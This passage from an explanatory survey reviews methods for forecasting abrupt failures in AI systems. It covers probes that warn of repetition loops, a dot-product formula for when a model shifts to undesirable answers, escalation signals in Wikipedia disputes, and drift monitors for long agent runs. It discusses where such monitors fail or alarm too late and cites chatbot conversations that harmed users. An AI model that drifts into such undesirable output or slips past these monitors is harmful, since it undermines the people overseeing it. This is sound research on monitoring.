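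Clarke and colleagues propose a method for when time is short. If a system consists of many similar parts that hardly affect each other, the observer can measure the variance across the parts at one moment instead of over many days. In their simulations, this method kept some skill when the pressure changed about ten times as fast as the usual indicators could handle, and it gave fewer false alarms. It failed when the parts were strongly linked. An operator with hundreds of separate assistants, each with its own stored notes, could compare them every day if they don't all depend on one overloaded server.

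An operator can also create a disturbance instead of waiting for one. Annelies Veraart and colleagues (2012) repeatedly diluted a culture of cyanobacteria under slowly increasing light and measured how fast it grew back. The recovery slowed as the culture approached collapse. Similarly, the operator of a chatbot service could send a short burst of artificial requests at the same quiet hour every week and record how long the response time takes to return to normal. Because the operator knows the size and time of each disturbance, a few such tests can replace a long series of natural fluctuations. However, they measure recovery only from the kind of disturbance the operator applies.

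## Forecasting a shift within one conversation or response

An operator who follows a daily metric may see only a few abrupt shifts a year, which is too few to measure how often an early warning works. Shifts within a single response are much easier to study. A language model can write thousands of responses overnight, and some go wrong at a particular token, which a reader can later mark as the onset. Researchers can also use the responses that never go wrong to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, which they can't do with a record of past collapses alone.

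### Warning of repetition loops

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind, called PREWARN, and applies it to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. Three open models (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. On the main test prompts, between 3.2% and 8.6% of responses ended in a loop.

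Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the onset of each loop, which is the first token of the pattern's first occurrence. At that point, a reader could not yet know that the pattern would repeat. Placing the onset later would make every alarm look earlier. People then checked every test response that had reached the limit and that Claude Sonnet 5 had been able to judge. They confirmed at least 97% of its loop verdicts for each model, but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of the confirmed loops.

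A monitor gives each token a score between 0 and 1 as the model writes it, and raises an alarm when the score first reaches a threshold $\tau$. PREWARN chooses the threshold on a separate set of validation responses. If $\beta$ is the share of healthy responses that the operator allows to raise an alarm, the threshold is

$$\tau^*(\beta) = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\text{healthy responses with an alarm}}{\text{all healthy responses}} \le \beta\right\}.$$

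The threshold then stays fixed for the test. Because $\beta$ applies to a whole response, checking at every token doesn't multiply the false alarms the way running a 5% test every day does. The lead is the position of the first alarm minus the position of the onset. An alarm at token 700 for a loop that begins at token 900 has a lead of −200 and is a warning. A positive lead means the monitor detected the loop only after it began.

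The monitors that warned best were linear probes, which compute their score from the model's internal vector $h_t$ at one layer:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t + b)}}.$$

The formula omits a step that rescales $h_t$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe runs on the unmodified model and adds almost no computation. Training an adapted probe also adjusts the layers below it with LoRA, and the operator has to run those layers a second time because the original model must stay unchanged.

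These are the results with $\beta$ at 5%. The random alarms flag each token with a fixed probability that uses up the same 5%.

| Model | Probe | First alarm before the onset | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Frozen | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus | Adapted | 72% | 25% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama | Frozen | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
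| Llama | Adapted | 58% | 34% | 182 tokens before |
| Mistral | Frozen | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Adapted | 39% | 17% | 44 tokens after |

On Apertus, the frozen probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before a loop began and 6% of earlier tokens, so its score rises as a loop approaches. On Mistral, the shares were 3% and 5%. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral may give little or no sign of a loop before it begins.

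Some of the probes' apparent ability to predict loops may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can improve its results by scoring long responses higher. All the probes did flag more tokens in longer healthy responses.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a failure this rare. Of 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 loop, and the frozen probe warns before 21 of those loops start. It also raises an alarm on about 54 of the 968 healthy responses. So only 28% of alarms raised before any loop has started are followed by one. On Llama, where loops are more common, the figure is 48%.

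With $\beta$ at 1%, the frozen probes' median first alarm came 38 tokens after the onset on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral. An earlier detector for reasoning models, which accumulates its scores with a CUSUM rule, caught 64% to 76% of loops before repetition started, but De Negri and colleagues point out that its false-positive rate was 24% to 34%.

The frozen probes also did worse on two kinds of prompt absent from their training data, programming contests and medical reasoning. They raised an alarm before 46% of loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm came after the loop had begun on every model. The threshold may explain part of this, because only about 0.3% of healthy responses to these prompts triggered an alarm, which made it in effect much stricter than a 5% limit on false alarms.

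Adapted probes performed better on average, but inconsistently. The Apertus probe warned before all 24 loops. The Llama probe warned before 95% of loops on programming problems but only 2% on medical ones, so an operator can't assume that a probe will work on a new subject.

### Why the usual score hid the difference

Researchers usually compare such monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), called AUC earlier. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

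All six probes in the table have an AUROC between 0.991 and 0.9995, although some usually warn and others usually don't. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit scores at least 0.998 on every model, but it can never warn in time because the loop has already used all the available length.

De Negri and colleagues showed that AUROC depends little on timing by rearranging one frozen probe's scores. With $\beta$ at 1%, the probe's first alarm came before the onset in 24% of loops. Shuffling the token scores within each response raised that figure to 96%, and keeping only the highest score in each response lowered it to 1%. The AUROC was 0.9998 in all three cases.

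A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis had the same problem, according to an evaluation cited by De Negri and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The program seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

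How much a late alarm matters depends on the failure. A typical Mistral loop runs for nearly 3,700 tokens, so stopping it 108 tokens after the onset avoids about 97% of the wasted text. If a model were giving instructions for making a weapon, 108 tokens could be too many. PREWARN could in principle also test warnings of harmful content, but De Negri and colleagues have so far applied it only to loops.

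### A formula for the turning point

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) try to forecast a change in an answer's content, for example from "the Earth is round" to "the Earth is flat". They use an order parameter, which in physics is a single number that shows which of several states a large system is in.

The calculation starts with three vectors from a late layer of the model. $C$ is the average internal vector over all tokens of the conversation so far. $B$ is the average for six example phrases that the researchers consider desirable, and $D$ the average for six undesirable ones. The order parameter is the dot product

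$$x = C \cdot (D - B),$$

which means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the products. In Pythia-12B, the largest model for which they tested the timing formula, each vector has 5,120 components. A positive $x$ means that the conversation overlaps more with the undesirable examples than with the desirable ones.

The timing formula comes from a simplified account of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives the steps. Attention weights each earlier item by the exponential of its dot product with the latest item. Suppose the model has answered a prompt $C$ with $n$ desirable phrases, each represented by $B$. The latest item is then $B$, and the weighted sum of everything so far is proportional to

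$$e^{B\cdot C}\,C + n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B.$$

The next phrase is whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with this sum. The undesirable phrase wins if

$$e^{B\cdot C}\,x + n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B\cdot(D-B) > 0.$$

If $x$ is positive, this holds at $n = 0$ and the answer is undesirable from the start. If $x$ is negative, the answer begins well, and what follows depends on $B\cdot(D-B)$. When that is negative too, every desirable phrase makes the next one more likely and the answer never shifts. When it is positive, every desirable phrase brings the shift closer, and solving for $n$ gives

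$$n^* = \frac{-x}{B\cdot(D-B)}\; e^{B\cdot(C-B)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. With $C\cdot B = 0.5$, $C\cdot D = 0.3$, $B\cdot B = 0.6$ and $B\cdot D = 0.7$, for instance, $x$ is −0.2 and $n^*$ is $2 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 1.8$. The model writes two desirable phrases and then an undesirable one.

A real model has many attention heads and layers, and other components that the derivation leaves out. Johnson and Huo ran one example through a fuller version of a single layer, with 50 sets of random weights. The shift came after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simplified version.

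Johnson and Huo then tested the formula on seven models, with 124 million to 12 billion weights, and three prompts: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed. They compare this with guessing by coin toss, which would do as well about once in 9,000 tries.

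A coin toss is too weak a baseline for the formula. In the earlier paper, which covered six of the seven models, always predicting "immediate" was right in 13 of 18 cases (72%), and the formula was right in 16. If 72% is also the right baseline for the larger test, a score of 19 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but they share three prompts and several of the models are closely related.

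A more serious problem is that, for immediate shifts, the prediction and the observation are nearly the same calculation. The researchers predict an immediate shift if, after the model has written one token, its internal state has at least as large a dot product with $D$ as with $B$. The earlier paper defines the observed shift as the first token at which the same comparison holds. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the formula can forecast what a model will say.

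As a separate check, Claude and human readers classified each sentence from the six smaller models, and their verdicts matched the internal measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both errors involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "the Earth is flat", so its vector lies close to the undesirable examples. The readers also counted off-topic and garbled sentences as undesirable, and models this small produce so many of them that an undesirable sentence is easy to predict.

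The forecast also depends on the choice of example phrases. When Johnson and Huo redrew the six phrases at random, the 95% intervals for many combinations of model and prompt included zero, so even the direction of the forecast was uncertain. They rely instead on $x$ having the same sign in all six models for the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts.

Johnson and Huo's largest test uses conversations that Stanford researchers collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. To their credit, they published their predictions eleven months before the collection came out. Across 207,443 chatbot turns, the odds of another undesirable turn rose with the share of undesirable turns so far (odds ratio 4.7), while the length of the conversation made no clear difference.

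That test uses labels for the messages instead of $x$, since the researchers did not have the chatbots' internal vectors. It shows that undesirable turns tend to follow undesirable turns, which would also happen if some conversations were about delusional subjects throughout. Johnson and Huo argue that the pattern rules out such explanations because the share of earlier undesirable turns mattered more than the user's latest message. But a lasting difference between conversations could also produce that result, since many earlier turns show what a conversation is about better than one message does.

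### Slowing down before an argument

Unlike the work on probes and the order parameter, *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) tests the theory of critical slowing down. It uses 652 disputes between human editors on Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which 389 ended in a personal attack and 263 stayed civil.

The underlying model concerns the probability $q$ that a writer tries to clear up a misunderstanding:

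$$q_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha q_t - \kappa)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the benefit when both writers try, $\beta$ (unrelated to PREWARN's limit) is how strongly benefits affect their choices, and $\kappa$ is the effort trying takes, which grows as the two attach different feelings to the same words. A high and a low level of $q$ can both be stable only if this curve's slope exceeds 1 somewhere. The slope is at most $\beta\alpha/4$, so an abrupt collapse requires $\beta\alpha > 4$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, cooperation collapses when $\kappa$ rises above 1.138 and returns only when $\kappa$ falls below 0.862.

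Litchiowong measured the difference in feeling with a program that assigns each message probabilities for 28 categories of emotion. For each word that both writers used in a similar context, she averaged the probabilities for each writer and computed the total variation distance between the two averages. She could do this for 500 of the 652 disputes. She then computed the variance of this distance over a moving window of five turns and measured its trend just before the attack, or before the end of a civil dispute.

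The trends differed between the two groups in the final window ($p = 0.001$), and the difference remained significant after a correction for testing several indicators. But the variance fell before attacks, whereas the theory predicts a rise. The average Kendall's tau was −0.20 before attacks, compared with −0.05 in civil disputes.

Litchiowong explains that the variance peaks before the tipping point and drops as the conversation settles into its new state. If so, earlier windows should show the peak. With the window moved back one turn, the difference had a $p$-value of 0.028, or about 0.056 after correction, which is not significant at the 5% level. With the window moved back two turns, the $p$-value was 0.34. The autocorrelation of another measure, how much consecutive messages differ in vocabulary, did rise before attacks, as the theory predicts.

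Even in the final window, the difference is too small to predict how a single dispute will end. At an effect size of 0.26 standard deviations, a dispute heading for an attack has a steeper fall in variance than a civil one in about 57% of pairs. A prediction program that combined several indicators from the first 60% of each dispute reached an AUC of at most 0.63.

A live monitor couldn't compute this measure of divergence, because each writer's average includes messages from later in the dispute. The divergence also showed no significant difference in a second collection, which had 1,169 Reddit discussions ($p = 0.27$). Litchiowong attributes this to shorter discussions and less reliable labels, but acknowledges that the Wikipedia result may not generalise.

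### Long runs by AI agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. Long runs give it more opportunity to drift, partly because its own earlier output becomes part of its input. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together. It combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

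$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,R + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,L.$$

$R$, $T$, $I$ and $L$ are each the average of three measures. $R$ covers response consistency, $T$ covers tool use, $I$ covers coordination between agents, and $L$ covers response length, new kinds of error, and how often people have to intervene. Rath computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

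In the paper, Rath simulated 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, assuming how the agents were organised and modelling their behaviour on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Drift became detectable, with the index below 0.85, after a median of 73 interactions, and task success fell from 87% to 51%. These results follow from the assumptions and were not observed in deployed agents, so operators shouldn't use 73 interactions as a schedule for resets.

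Because the index is an average, it can also hide a failure in a single measure. The rate of human intervention has a weight of $0.20/3$, or 0.067. If people had to override every decision while the other eleven measures stayed perfect, the index would be 0.93, well above either threshold.

De Negri and colleagues summarise several monitors tested on recorded agent runs, but none of the tests both fixes a false-alarm rate and measures the timing of alarms against a marked onset. PrefixGuard sets its false-alarm rate on successful runs, as PREWARN does on healthy responses. But its runs are labelled only by whether they eventually failed, so it measures how long before the end of a run an alarm came. An alarm 20 steps before the end could be 30 steps after the first mistake.

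PreAct-Bench stops each run before any openly unethical step and tests whether a monitor can predict if one will follow. However, half of its runs are unethical. Such runs are presumably rare in deployment, so a monitor's alarms will be right much less often there than on the benchmark.

### One number from text or from internal vectors

Every forecast in this section relies on a single number, but the methods compute it from different data. The probes and the order parameter each combine thousands of internal variables. The Wikipedia study applied an emotion classifier to text alone. Rath's index combines twelve simulated measures of outputs and behavior.

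PREWARN allows the fairest comparison because De Negri and colleagues tested text-based rules on the same responses as the probe, with the same false-alarm limit. On Apertus, the best text-based rule counted how many recent word sequences had already occurred. Its first alarm came before the onset in 30% of the loops it flagged, compared with 25% for random alarms and 66% for the frozen probe. Two rules based on the model's confidence in each token did worse than random alarms, at 11% and 13%. Repetition shows in the text only after the first cycle is complete, and confidence rises only once the model is copying that cycle.

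The model computes its internal vectors from the prompt and the text so far, so they contain no information about the coming loop that someone with the weights and that text couldn't compute. The probe predicts loops better than a count of repeated words because it was trained to find, among thousands of dimensions, a direction that changes before a loop. The word count measures a direction fixed in advance, which turns out to change late. A daily metric can fail for the same reason if it is poorly aligned with the direction in which a system is losing stability.

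This also limits how far the probes' success applies to an operator with a daily metric. Whoever runs a model can read its full state during a response, though they must know which part to read, whereas much of the state of a deployed service can't be observed, including the provider's plans and the users' changing habits. Finding the right direction took 567 looping responses in the training data for Apertus, and more than 1,400 for each of the other two models. At three abrupt shifts a year, collecting 567 examples from a deployed service would take about 190 years.

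Only operators who host the model themselves can use a probe, and it works only for the failure it was trained on. They would have to check it after every model update, as with safety classifiers that read internal embeddings.
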